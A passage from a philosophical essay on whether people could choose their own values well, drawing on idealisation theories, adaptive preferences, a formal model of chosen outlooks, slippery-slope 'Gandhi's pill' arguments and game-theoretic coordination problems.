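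Yudkowsky also describes three ways the method can become unreliable. *Spread* means a person's idealised wishes are unpredictable or could go several ways. *Muddle* means they contradict each other. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. He thinks distance and spread should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than a warning not to do it. If a far wiser version of someone would hate the result of a change, she has a good reason to stop, even if she can't understand the objection. She should be more careful about accepting a change that only this distant self can recommend.

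The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that there may be no single wiser self to consult. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with flowing nanoscale mirrors. This being says that the mirrors are a little like happiness, though they aren't conscious. Carlsmith would share its values if he went through the same process, but people who are brainwashed also come to share the values instilled in them. The same doubt arises in a less exotic case, where a novel without any false statements or errors of logic reliably turns altruistic readers into egoists. Someone who knows this has to decide whether a properly idealised version of herself would have read it.

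Full information may not settle the matter either, because the order in which a person learns things could affect which values she ends up with. The young Russian might stay a socialist if he spent ten years among the peasants before learning to run an estate, but become a conservative if he did these in the reverse order. Letting him choose the procedure by his present values makes those values immune from criticism. Letting his idealised self choose it is circular, because someone must first decide how to idealise him. Almost any procedure, including Gandhi's pill, can pass the test of being approved by the person it produces.

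Carlsmith still thinks idealisation can be useful. Different procedures may disagree about a lot but agree that some choices are mistakes. Hardly any plausible version of Gandhi would want the pill, no matter how he studied or what he read. For harder choices, Carlsmith thinks a person can treat her possible wiser selves as advisers, but none of them has final authority, and she will sometimes have to decide for herself what to become. Idealised values are therefore more useful for ruling out terrible changes than for choosing among the rest.

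### Whether anyone can choose the values she chooses by

The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody can choose all of her values. A person who chooses her values for reasons must already have some principles or preferences to choose by. If she chose those as well, she must have used still earlier ones, and so on. To choose them all, she would have to complete an infinite series of choices. Strawson concludes that ultimate moral responsibility is impossible.

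His argument shows that more control over their values won't free people from the luck of their upbringing. The young socialist and the heir who despises his tenants would use the same power in opposite ways, and neither chose the values he started with. The argument leaves open the possibility that a person can change some of her values for the better while relying on the others, as a ship's crew can replace a rotten plank while standing on the rest.

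Charles Taylor made a related objection to "radical choice", meaning a choice of values that rests on no earlier values. Jean-Paul Sartre had described a young man torn between caring for his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. Taylor argued that the man is torn because both claims already seem binding to him. If he had created them by choosing, he could end his dilemma by cancelling one. If he chose without any sense of which was more important, he would only be giving in to an inclination, like someone picking one cake over another. Taylor thought people can still question their deepest values by trying to put into words what they feel only dimly, and that they can learn this way because some attempts are better than others.

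In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz explains how someone could rationally choose a goal to pursue for its own sake. He calls a goal "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery, if a person achieves it by acquiring other goals. A student who wants a career worth devoting herself to might satisfy this wish by choosing medicine. She then cares about medicine for itself, not as a way of having a career. She didn't need to choose her wish for something to live for, so no further goal is needed to explain why she chose it. But a violent political movement can give someone a great deal to live for, so a choice can be rational in Schmidtz's sense and still be bad for other people.

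Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is more concerned with how people acquire values they don't yet understand. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student doesn't love classical music, but she isn't taking the class only for the grade. She has a vague idea that something in the music is worth loving, and she corrects that idea by listening to the music and to her teacher. Her new value doesn't follow from her old ones, but she doesn't pick it at random. Callard replies to Strawson that people can create themselves gradually in this way, by taking their standard from the person they are trying to become, even though they only partly grasp it.

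On this account, neither Gandhi after the pill nor the older Russian has learned anything merely by changing. The pill would give Gandhi a desire to kill without showing him anything good about killing, and the Russian drifted into cynicism without trying to understand it. Owen comes closer, since he was responding to what he saw in the trenches, though he didn't set out to become a pacifist. If Callard is right, editing values in an afternoon might lose something that slower methods have. A student who installed a love of opera directly would have no chance to find out, while she was still undecided, whether opera deserved it.

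But a slow process can also go wrong. A recruit to a criminal gang may start by vaguely admiring its older members, let them correct him, and come to value a kind of loyalty that requires him to beat people. Callard can say that he has only been deceived about what is valuable, but then she needs a standard that doesn't depend on how he acquired his values or how he now feels about them.

### What counts as a moral improvement

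Which standard is available for judging a change of values depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels, so for them, improving moral outcomes means making them better in fact. On this view, more control over values could leave everyone pleased with themselves while the world got worse. It could also bring people closer to the truth, if thoughtful people can discover moral truths and are moved by them.

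A subjectivist thinks that things are good or bad relative to someone's attitudes. If he uses the chooser's own attitudes, the answer to the main question is nearly trivial, because people with more control can have the values they approve of. Control then improves things by their own standards unless they misjudge the consequences or change their minds. But a subjectivist who cares about the peasants can instead judge the Russian by how the peasants live, and call the loss of the Russian's ideals a change for the worse. He can't claim, though, that the older Russian has overlooked a moral fact that holds for everybody.

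Constructivists think moral truths are the results of a suitable procedure. On one version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Gandhi's victims could reasonably reject any principle that allowed him to kill them, so the pill would make him worse, however much he liked the result. Carlsmith's objection to people who idealise applies here too, because constructivists have to explain why their procedure is the right one. Some constructivists start only from each person's own point of view and don't assume that everyone will reach the same conclusions, so their view is close to subjectivism.

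These disagreements matter most for controversial changes. If a man makes himself more patriotic, more devout or less concerned about animals, a realist may think there is a fact about whether he has improved, while a subjectivist may think there are only different people's judgments. The disagreements also affect what one should expect in the long run. People who think carefully about their values might gradually come to agree if they can discover moral truths, but may remain as far apart as before if there are none to discover.

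For many ordinary changes, metaethics makes much less difference. The father who stops hitting his children has improved according to any of these views, at least if the subjectivist cares about children. People who disagree about the nature of morality can also use the same evidence about a change's effects. If they all care how the peasants live, they can check whether people in the Russian's villages have enough to eat.

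## Whether people can choose values reliably

People who agree about what counts as a moral improvement can still choose their own values badly. A doctor who could edit what she cares about might pick the values that make her life easier and believe those values are wiser. She might misjudge what a new value would lead her to do. Or she might change slightly every year, approve of each change, and end up with values she would have refused to adopt in a single step.

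### Choosing what suits oneself

In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), called this adaptive preference formation. The fox has learned nothing about the grapes, and his desire changes only because he can't have them. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which a person knows her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. A runner who ruins her knee and sets out to become fond of chess is planning her character. If she instead finds herself thinking that running was always dull, she is more like the fox.

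It is hard to say exactly how adaptive preferences differ from planned ones. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three suggestions in Elster's book and rejects them all. The first is that adaptation is a merely causal process, but planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but getting hungry is unconscious too, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. The third is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while wishes about one's own preferences shape planned ones. But a wife in a chauvinistic society may wish to have only obedient desires because she sees no other life open to her, so the wish itself can be an adaptation.

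Colburn answers that adaptation depends on covert influence, meaning an influence that could not explain the person's preference once she knew about it. The fox can't go on sincerely believing that the grapes are sour if he knows he believes it only because they are out of reach. But the runner knows why she took up chess and can still like it.

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have, are fully rational and worth pursuing, even though other philosophers have dismissed them as sour grapes. For example, a runner who has taken up chess might be happy with it however she came to like it.

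People can also have sour grapes about their duties. A man who finds it hard to visit his elderly mother may come to believe that she hardly notices his visits. *Mindful Economics* describes research on beliefs that people hold partly because they meet a need, such as the need to see themselves as moral. More control over his values would let the man decide openly what to care about, but he might consciously choose to care less about family and more about "living fully" without noticing that he wanted an excuse.

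He might also know that he is dropping the duty because it is a nuisance. Then he is planning his character, and neither Elster nor Colburn would object to the change as adaptation, although his mother would be just as lonely. Their distinction between character planning and adaptation concerns how freely a person forms her preferences, and a free choice can still be selfish.

### A model of chosen outlooks

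Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, offer a mathematical model of how people might choose the outlook by which they judge their experiences. A person with outlook *a* considers a new outlook *a′*, which would lead her to take some action *z*(*a′*). In the simplest case, she picks the *a′* that maximises

(1 − λ)*U*(*a′*, *z*(*a′*)) + λ*U*(*a*, *z*(*a′*)).

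*U* measures how good a life seems to someone with a given outlook. The first term is how good her new life will seem to her after the change, and the second is how good that life seems to her now. The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Someone with a λ of 1 judges every change by her present values, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. Someone with a λ of 0 cares only about how satisfied she will be afterwards. Bernheim and his co-authors call this trait "mindset flexibility", and a low λ means a flexible mindset.

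Here is a constructed example. Anna can follow an easy pursuit or lead a demanding life of helping others. There are two pure outlooks, and each rates the two lives differently:

| Outlook | Easy pursuit | Life of helping |
|---|---|---|
| Loves ease (*a* = 1) | 10 | 0 |
| Loves helping (*a* = 0) | 2 | 6 |

Anna's outlook is a mixture that puts a weight of *a* = 0.2 on the first row and 0.8 on the second. She rates the easy pursuit at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 and helping at 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so she prefers helping and does it.

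Now suppose that she can choose her outlook. Bernheim and colleagues prove that in a case like this one of the pure outlooks is always best, so she only has to compare two changes:

- If she comes to love helping, the change scores 6(1 − λ) + 4.8λ = 6 − 1.2λ.
- If she comes to love ease, it scores 10(1 − λ) + 3.6λ = 10 − 6.4λ.

The second score is higher whenever λ is below about 0.77. If λ is 0.7, the scores are 5.16 and 5.52, so Anna makes herself love ease and gives up helping. She does this even though she prefers helping and gives her present outlook more than twice the weight of her new one. If λ were below 0.5, even someone who loved helping wholeheartedly would switch. Someone who already loved ease would not switch to helping, because the life of helping could score at most 6 and her present life already scores 10.

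Anna gives up helping because she expects to enjoy the other life more once she has learned to enjoy it. She isn't weak-willed, and she isn't mistaken about what her new life will be like. The people she would have helped affect the calculation only through her own satisfaction, so it makes no difference how many of them there are.

The model doesn't always predict selfishness, though. If people who love helping rated that life at 12 instead of 6, Anna would choose it whatever her λ, and even someone who loves only ease would switch to it if her λ were below one sixth. Flexible people move towards the outlook whose holders are most pleased with their own lives. The model would therefore support optimism if kind people are the most satisfied, but the participants in Sun and Berman's *What's In It for Me?* expected other changes to make them happier than moral improvement would.

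The example assumes that Anna can change her outlook without effort or loss and knows how satisfied she will be afterwards. It also puts both outlooks' ratings on one scale, which is the difficulty Pettigrew faces when he averages the values of different selves. Most importantly, it assumes that she will trade helping for enough satisfaction. If she thinks she has a duty to help that no amount of later enjoyment could cancel, the formula doesn't describe her. The proofs also don't show how large λ is in real people. If most people are nearly as inflexible as Gandhi, they will rarely abandon their better values or improve their worse ones.

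Bernheim and his co-authors also consider a person barred from one way of life by a ban that could end at any time. In their model, she can move step by step towards an outlook that suits the life she is allowed. She returns to her old outlook if the ban ends early, but if it ends late, she keeps the new one and no longer wants what she was denied. She resembles the fox, except that she chooses each step because it makes her situation easier to bear. Elster's worry about utilitarianism applies to her too. If only satisfied wants count, a ban long enough for people to adapt to can seem to do them no harm.

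### Foreseeing what a new value will bring

Real people don't know in advance what a new outlook will feel like. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her main example is having a first child. She also imagines a person who is offered the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends who have accepted all say that it is wonderful, but that no human could understand what it is like. Paul argues that people facing such a choice can't choose rationally by imagining each life and picking the one they would like better, and that they can only decide whether they want to find out who they would become.

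Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised a similar problem in "Big Decisions" (2006). She discusses decisions that people know will transform them and can't be undone. She mentions a man who put off having children because all his friends had become boring when they became parents. Eventually he had a child, became as boring as they were, and was happy. He had predicted the change correctly but had not been able to see it as his later self would.

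Not knowing what it is like to hold a value matters less for moral outcomes than it may seem. Gandhi can know that people would die if he came to enjoy killing, without knowing what that enjoyment is like. Observers can also measure how people with a certain value treat others, so a woman who wonders whether parenthood would make her less generous to strangers can look at how much parents give to charity. But she can't be sure she would behave as they do, and for a value that nobody has chosen directly before, there would be no one to observe.

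Psychologists have tested how well people predict their own feelings, a skill they call affective forecasting. In a 1998 paper, Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the first five years after their tenure decision. On a seven-point scale, they predicted about 5.9 if they got tenure and 3.4 if they didn't. People who had been through the decision within the past five years reported about 5.2 and 4.7. The predicted difference was 2.5 points, and the actual difference was about 0.5. Gilbert and his colleagues suggested that people overlook how good they are at making the best of bad news.

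Later research has made these errors look smaller. Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that participants in such studies often predicted how they would feel about an event, but researchers later asked them how they felt in general, when they might have had other things on their minds. Levine's group found that people were much more accurate when both questions were about the event. Timothy Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. Also in 2012, Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling pooled earlier results and found a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the feelings people predicted and those they later reported. People who expected to be more upset than others therefore did tend to be more upset, though people still seem to exaggerate their future feelings.

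Exaggeration could still change Anna's choice. Suppose a lover of ease would rate the easy pursuit at 7, but Anna imagines a rating of 10. On the true figures, she should switch only if her λ is below about 0.36. With a λ of 0.7, she would give up helping because of a mistake, and the people she used to help would be worse off.

People may also misjudge how much their values will change if they do nothing. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people between 18 and 68. At every age, people reported more change in their personalities, values and tastes over the past ten years than they expected over the next ten. They may have overestimated how much they had changed, but if their memories were roughly right, people tend to think they have finished changing when they haven't. Someone who thinks her values have stopped changing might make them permanent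 because she expects to agree with them later anyway.

For other people, the most important question is whether a person can predict her own conduct. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked American students whether they would buy a flower in an upcoming charity sale. About 83% said they would, and the students guessed that 56% of their peers would. Only 43% did. The students predicted other people's generosity better than their own, which fits the evidence that people have an inflated view of their own morals. Someone who makes herself value generosity may likewise expect to give away far more than she will. None of these researchers gave anyone a new value, however, so their studies show only that people have trouble predicting themselves as they are, which is easier than predicting themselves with new values.

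### Changing by small steps

In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Gandhi would refuse to become a murderer even for a million dollars, but he is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. With 99% of his reluctance, he would still be a pacifist and very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives. He takes the pill, and then he gets the same offer again.

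Suppose each pill removes 1% of Gandhi's original reluctance to murder, and each version of Gandhi is comfortable taking five more pills, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five. But the man who decides about the sixth has only 95% of that reluctance. He thinks the original Gandhi was a little self-righteous and sees no great harm in going down to 90%. At 90%, he is willing to go down to 85%. After twenty rounds of five pills, he has no reluctance left.

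Each step seems acceptable to Gandhi because he judges it against his current position, using values that the earlier steps have already changed. Under his original values he would have rejected the whole series, but he no longer uses those values to decide.

The model of chosen outlooks produces the same pattern without any pills. In another example with made-up numbers, a lawyer judges each change by giving equal weight to her present outlook and the new one. She rates her legal aid work at 6, commercial practice at 5 and defending polluters at 0. If she came to love commercial practice, she would rate it at 8 and defending polluters at 7. If she came to love defending polluters, she would rate that at 10.

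The lawyer won't go straight from legal aid to defending polluters, because that change scores 5 and staying scores 6. But learning to love commercial practice scores 6.5, so she does that first. From there, defending polluters scores 8.5 and staying scores 8, so she moves again. Bernheim and colleagues prove that people who expect each new outlook to last can move only to outlooks under which they rate their lives more highly than they did under the previous one. They therefore never return to an earlier outlook, so the lawyer won't go back to legal aid.

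People can't always prevent this danger, even when they foresee it. Bernheim and his co-authors also analyse a case in which one outlook makes a person more content than another, whatever they do. One example would be a campaigner who envies easygoing people but wants to keep campaigning. She makes herself a little more easygoing, which lets her enjoy the work more. With her changed outlook, she then chooses to go a little further, and after enough of these steps she gives up campaigning. In the model, she foresees this from the start and keeps her early steps small to delay it, but she can't prevent it.

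Gradual change can also be good, so an argument against taking the first step may rule out good changes too. Such an argument holds that people shouldn't do something now because it will lead them to do a more extreme version later, which they shouldn't do. Douglas (2010), in *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments*, replies that if people will choose the extreme version later, that is some reason to think it may be right, since they may have learned something by then.

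The strength of that reason depends on what changed them. A doctor who slowly becomes willing to stop treating dying patients may have learned from watching many of them suffer, so her later opinion deserves some respect. Gandhi's later opinion deserves none, because he learned nothing from taking the pills. Anna and the lawyer fall somewhere in between, because they have learned that another life is more enjoyable but have learned nothing about what they owe to other people.

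### How a fixed limit helps

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to choose a limit before he starts. He could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep the oath, he could leave the things he treasures most with a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a "Schelling fence" because it is a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people treat as special and can therefore agree to defend. In this case, Gandhi's earlier and later selves have to agree.

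Alexander's example of playing a computer game late at night when he has work in the morning shows why an arbitrary line can work. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth it, and at ten past twelve they seem worth it again. If he has decided beforehand to stop at midnight, he can see the choice as one between stopping then and probably playing all night, rather than between stopping at midnight and stopping at ten past.

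The psychiatrist George Ainslie bases his general theory of self-control on experiments in which people and animals change their preferences as a reward comes nearer. He argues that people have good reason to distrust their future selves, but can protect themselves with personal rules, under which they treat each choice as evidence of how they will choose later. A drinker who takes one glass tonight has evidence that he will take one tomorrow too, so he stands to lose more than one evening's sobriety.

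Gandhi's problem is harder than the gamer's. The gamer will want to be rested in the morning whatever he does tonight, but each pill makes Gandhi care less about what the limit protects. At 95%, he still doesn't want to become a murderer, so he has a strong reason to stop if he understands that a sixth pill will probably lead to a hundredth. At 40%, that prospect might hardly bother him. He should therefore set the limit early, while he still dreads becoming a murderer, and the friend who holds his possessions matters more with each pill he takes. Even with an early limit, once Gandhi is at 95% he would like to set a new one at 90%.

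### Safeguards and their costs

A trial period would help with poor foresight. The doctor could adopt a new value for three months and learn how she behaves, including things she would never have predicted. Her patients and colleagues could report on her too, and they would be better judges than she is of whether she had become kinder. But if she still has the new value when the trial ends, she will use it to judge the trial. In the main case Bernheim and colleagues analyze, a person who is kept from one of two ways of life for long enough adopts an outlook that suits the other, and keeps it after the restriction ends. A long enough tax or subsidy has the same effect. A long trial of a new way of life could therefore make someone approve of it whether or not it was good for anyone.

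The doctor could avoid this by having her old values return automatically when the trial ends, then using her memories of it to decide whether to adopt the new ones. She could also write down beforehand what would count as failure. Other people would still bear the risk while she experiments, and slow effects may not appear within three months. Some values also don't suit trials. A man can't learn much about being a loyal friend if he and his friends know that his loyalty will end on a set date.

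Reversibility protects people from mistakes only if they still want to go back. Anna could return to helping, but she wouldn't want to. Being able to reverse a change also makes good values less dependable. A father who had given up his violent temper could restore it during a quarrel over custody, and a business partner who had made herself honest could undo the change just before a profitable fraud. People trust each other partly because they can't easily change what they care about. A man who could drop his kindness whenever it required a sacrifice might be kind only when it was easy.

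Delay works best against passing moods. If the doctor had to wait a month between asking for a change and receiving it, she wouldn't lose her compassion because of one dreadful shift. The delay would also have to apply to reversing a change, which would stop the father from getting his temper back in the middle of a quarrel. Delay does little against steady self-interest, because Anna would reach the same conclusion a month later. Calm people aren't always better judges either, as Huck's plan to report Jim shows. Delay also harms people when the change is a good one, since the violent father's children would have to live with his temper for another month.

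Giving the earlier self a veto offers the most protection against drift. Gandhi could arrange for his friend to refuse him the sixth pill, just as the young Russian asked his wife never to release him from his document. A person might also try to become stubborn. Bernheim and his co-authors consider what happens if people can choose both their outlook and how much weight to give their present one. A version of the campaigner that wants her next self to keep campaigning will also make that self as inflexible as possible. This slows the drift but doesn't ultimately stop it.

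The veto also has the most serious drawback, because it blocks learning as well as corruption. If Wilfred Owen's younger self had held a veto, Owen would have stayed enthusiastic about the war. A hired killer could use Alexander's fence as easily as Gandhi could. If someone paid the killer to take pills that each made him 1% gentler, he could take five and have a friend make sure he never took a sixth.

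A narrower veto would lose less. It could apply only to changes that would make the person readier to harm others, so that Gandhi could block further pills but the killer could not block reform. It could also expire after some years, or be lifted if the later self could explain what she had learned to someone who hadn't changed. Gandhi at 40% could report only that killing bothered him less, whereas Owen could describe the trenches. But somebody would have to decide what counts as harm and whether the explanation was good enough. People who may choose their own safeguards could also decline this one, and the killer would have good reason to choose an ordinary veto instead.

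## Coordination: when each person's best choice of values leaves everyone worse off

Even people who choose their values carefully, and know exactly what those values will lead them to do, can leave each other worse off. One reason is that people react to each other's values. Some tenants will pay late if they know their landlord hates confrontation, but they will probably pay on time if they know he would sue over ten pounds, and then he may never need to sue. A person can therefore have a reason to acquire a value because of how others will treat her once she has it, whether or not the value is good.

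Game theory studies choices like this, where the best option depends on what others do. A player's material payoff is what she actually gains or loses, whatever she has chosen to care about. Someone who starts out selfish will judge a change in her values by its effect on that payoff.

### Kindness in a prisoner's dilemma

Olga and Ravi are traders in different cities who ship goods to each other. Each has to decide whether to send sound goods or rubbish before seeing what the other has sent. Their material payoffs, with Olga's first, are:

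| | Ravi is honest | Ravi cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Olga is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Olga cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, Olga does better by cheating whatever Ravi does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if he cheats. Ravi is in the same position, so both cheat and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had been honest.

Now suppose that Olga comes to care about Ravi's payoff and values each unit of it at *w* units of her own. If he is honest, honesty is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and cheating is worth 5, so honesty is at least as good when *w* is 2/3 or more. If he cheats, honesty is worth 5*w* to her and cheating is worth 1 + *w*, so honesty is at least as good when *w* is 1/4 or more. With a weight of 2/3 or more, she has no reason to cheat whatever he does, which makes honesty a dominant choice in game theory. At a weight of 1/2, she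 would cheat an honest partner but be honest with a cheat, because he gains so much from her honesty.

The choice between kindness and selfishness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, with the same four payoffs as before. If Ravi is kind, Olga gets 3 by becoming kind and 5 by staying selfish. If he is selfish, she gets 0 by becoming kind and 1 by staying selfish. She does better by staying selfish either way, and so does Ravi. Both therefore stay selfish and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both had a weight of 2/3 or more.

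The result depends on the values people start with. If Olga already gives Ravi's payoff a weight of 2/3 or more, she will use that weight to decide whether to become selfish, and she will refuse, much as Gandhi refuses his pill. If she starts out selfish, she has no reason to change her values in this game, even though she can.

### Kindness only towards people who share it

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a solution in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Olga could become honest only with people who have the same disposition, instead of with everyone. If two such people recognise each other, they get 3 each, and selfish traders get nothing out of them.

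Recognition is never perfect, so whether a person gains from the change depends on how often people misjudge each other. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and *q* the chance that a selfish person who meets one of them fools and exploits her. In all other meetings, both people cheat and each gets 1.

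- A conditional cooperator meets another with probability *r*, and gains 2 if they recognise each other. She meets a selfish person with probability 1 − *r*, and loses 1 if he fools her. She expects 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.
- A selfish person gains 4 whenever he fools a conditional cooperator. He expects 1 + 4*rq*.

The conditional cooperator does better if 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 4*rq*. Dividing by 2*rq* and rearranging gives

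*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they must recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as selfish people fool them. The threshold rises to 6.5 times if a tenth are conditional cooperators, and to 51.5 times if only one in a hundred is. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and the change benefits a person only if more than a fifth of the population has already made it. A town of selfish traders might therefore never start to change, even though it could reach full cooperation if a quarter of them had already done so. A small group can overcome this problem by trading mostly among themselves, which raises *r* in their own dealings.

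The formula treats *r* as fixed and assumes that if one conditional cooperator recognises another, the recognition is mutual. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation. But he objects that the argument may apply only to one chooser who joins people who merely follow rules. If everyone is choosing values at once, Olga can't take the others' values as given.

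Gauthier's idea that people can cooperate while their preferences stay the same also has a problem. Suppose that Olga has convinced Ravi that she is disposed to deal honestly with people like herself, and his sound goods are already on the ship. She still wants as much profit as possible, and she no longer needs the disposition to convince him. If she can drop it now, she will, and Ravi could have foreseen this. If she can't, it forces her to do something she has no reason to do. MacIntosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, concludes that she should instead change her preferences so that she really wants to deal honestly with people like herself. Control over values could then secure cooperation that a promise between selfish people cannot.

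In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), MacIntosh defends the general principle. People usually come to want something because they see something good in it or because it helps them get something else. MacIntosh adds that they can also have reason to want something because *wanting* it would serve the wants they already have. For example, a teenager who longs for acceptance learns that he will get it only if he stops depending on other people's approval. Once he has changed, he has no reason to change back, because he now judges by his new preferences. Olga also has no reason to change back after Ravi's ship has sailed, and this makes her trustworthy, although the same inability to see a reason to go back was the danger in the case of Gandhi's pills.

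The new preferences need careful design. If Olga wants to be honest only if Ravi wants to be honest, and Ravi wants to be honest only if Olga does, then neither wants to be honest yet and nothing makes either of them start wanting to. MacIntosh avoids this circle by ranking several preferences. Olga's strongest preference is to cheat anyone who will probably cheat her, anyone who cheats everyone, and anyone who is honest with *everyone*. Her next strongest is for an exchange in which both sides are honest, and she wants to be honest with people who have the same priorities.

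This ranking is profitable but morally unattractive. Someone who is honest with everyone will be honest with Olga whatever she does, so she profits by cheating him, even though most people would call him the morally best trader in the market. Olga could choose a less profitable ranking that spared him, but someone who chose her values purely for profit would not.

Olga could also learn to be satisfied with a payoff that is good enough. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) studies people who treat some different payoffs as equally good. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 10 each and exploiting a cooperator pays 11. If both players regard all payoffs of 10 or more as equally good, neither cares about the extra 1, and cooperation is stable. Neither can do better by becoming greedy again, because a contented partner will still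 defend himself when he would otherwise get less than 10. Olga and Ravi would need to regard 3 as being as good as 5, but they wouldn't need to care about each other.

MacIntosh's main example in the 1992 paper shows that the same reasoning can favour worse values. The leader of a nuclear power wants as little harm as possible. An enemy will attack unless the leader would retaliate, but once an attack has happened, retaliation would only kill more people. MacIntosh argues that the leader should make himself want to retaliate, because the threat would then be real and would probably prevent an attack. He should change his values as little as possible, so that he still hates harming people except when he is retaliating against attackers whom the threat could have deterred.

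Gregory Kavka objected that the leader would be arranging his own corruption. MacIntosh replies that the new preferences look corrupt only by the standard of the old ones, and that the change was justified by that same standard. This may show that the leader is rational, but it doesn't make the outcome good. The threat may save lives on average if it makes war much less likely, but if it fails, the leader will kill millions of people for nothing and will want to do it. On a smaller scale, a landlord who became vindictive so that his tenants would pay on time might ruin a family over ten pounds of unpaid rent.

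In *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), Amartya Sen considered which preferences a moral person would have in a prisoner's dilemma. As MacIntosh explains, Sen compared the usual selfish ranking with two others. People with "assurance" preferences like mutual honesty best, but would rather cheat than be the only honest one. People with "other-regarding" preferences would rather be honest whatever the other person does. Sen pointed out that if both players act as if they had either of these other rankings, both do better even by their original selfish preferences. He also suggested that morality can involve a ranking of the rankings, which later writers call a meta-ranking. Olga may have selfish preferences and still think other-regarding ones better, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a craving and wishes he didn't.

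MacIntosh objects that none of this gives Olga a reason to change on her own. If she adopts other-regarding preferences, a selfish Ravi can exploit her. If she adopts assurance preferences and they act in secret, each still needs a reason to expect the other to be honest. Sen thought knowing each other's preferences would give them this assurance, but MacIntosh thinks it wouldn't. Still, Sen also wanted people to encourage moral preferences in each other, as parents and schools do. A group can use a meta-ranking to identify which values it would be good for everyone to have, even if no selfish member gains by changing first.

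### Why some change of values nearly always pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, Olga can't influence a selfish partner by becoming kind. Most situations are less rigid, because people can adjust how hard they work or how much they charge when others do. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), the economists Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel explain that a disposition such as altruism, spite or overconfidence affects a person's material payoff in two ways. The direct effect comes from her own conduct. If she was already maximizing her payoff, a very slight change in what she does barely lowers it, just as a small step from the top of a smooth hill barely lowers a walker. The indirect effect comes from how others respond, and it can be much larger.

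Their companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), proves that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's material payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits that player. Purely selfish preferences are therefore rarely the most profitable. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel were studying evolution, in which types with higher payoffs become more common, but they analyse it as a game in which each player picks a type. The same mathematics thus applies to people who deliberately choose their values, provided that others can see what they have chosen.

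The theorem concerns the person who has the distortion, and everyone else may gain or lose. Two constructed examples show both results.

Two people fish the same lake. Each unit of effort returns 12 minus their total effort, so if one puts in *x* and the other *y*, the first earns *x*(12 − *x* − *y*). If both care only about their earnings, each puts in 4 and earns 16. Suppose one makes herself enjoy fishing, as if each unit of effort earned her an extra 3. She puts in 6, and the other, seeing that the lake is more crowded, cuts back to 3. She now earns 18 and he earns 9. He can earn more by acquiring a taste for fishing too. If one person's taste is worth *s* per unit of effort, the most profitable taste for the other is worth (12 − *s*)/4, so neither can earn more by changing taste once both tastes are worth 2.4. Each then puts in 4.8, the return falls to 2.4 per unit, and each earns about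 11.5, down from 16.

Together they would do best if each put in 3 units of effort and earned 18. They would do this if each acquired a dislike of effort of 3 per unit. But if only one did so, the other would profit most by acquiring a taste for effort of 3.75 per unit. The one who liked effort would then earn about 28, and the one who disliked it less than 3. This is a collective action problem, because each does best by not acquiring the dislike, though both would be better off if both acquired it.

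The two fishers may not notice that anything has gone wrong. If they count enjoyment of the work as well as earnings, each rates the result at about 23, compared with 16 before. If that enjoyment makes their lives better, perhaps they haven't lost anything. But they work more and catch fewer fish, and anyone who buys the fish or wants to use the lake later is worse off.

The other example is a partnership in which each person's effort makes the other's more productive. A partner who puts in *x* while the other puts in *y* gets 12*x* + *xy* − 2*x*². If both are selfish, each puts in 4 and gets 32. Suppose one of them comes to value effort for its own sake, at about 1.07 per unit. She works slightly harder, which encourages him to do the same. Her payoff rises only to 32.1, but his rises to 33.2. He will want to acquire the taste too, and their choices settle at about 1.09 per unit each. Each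 then puts in about 4.4 and gets about 33.3.

| | Both selfish | Each chooses the most profitable taste | Best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 16 | 11.5 | 18 |
| Partnership | 32 | 33.3 | 36 |

Even in the partnership, the two gain only about a third of what they could, because neither takes account of how much the other benefits.

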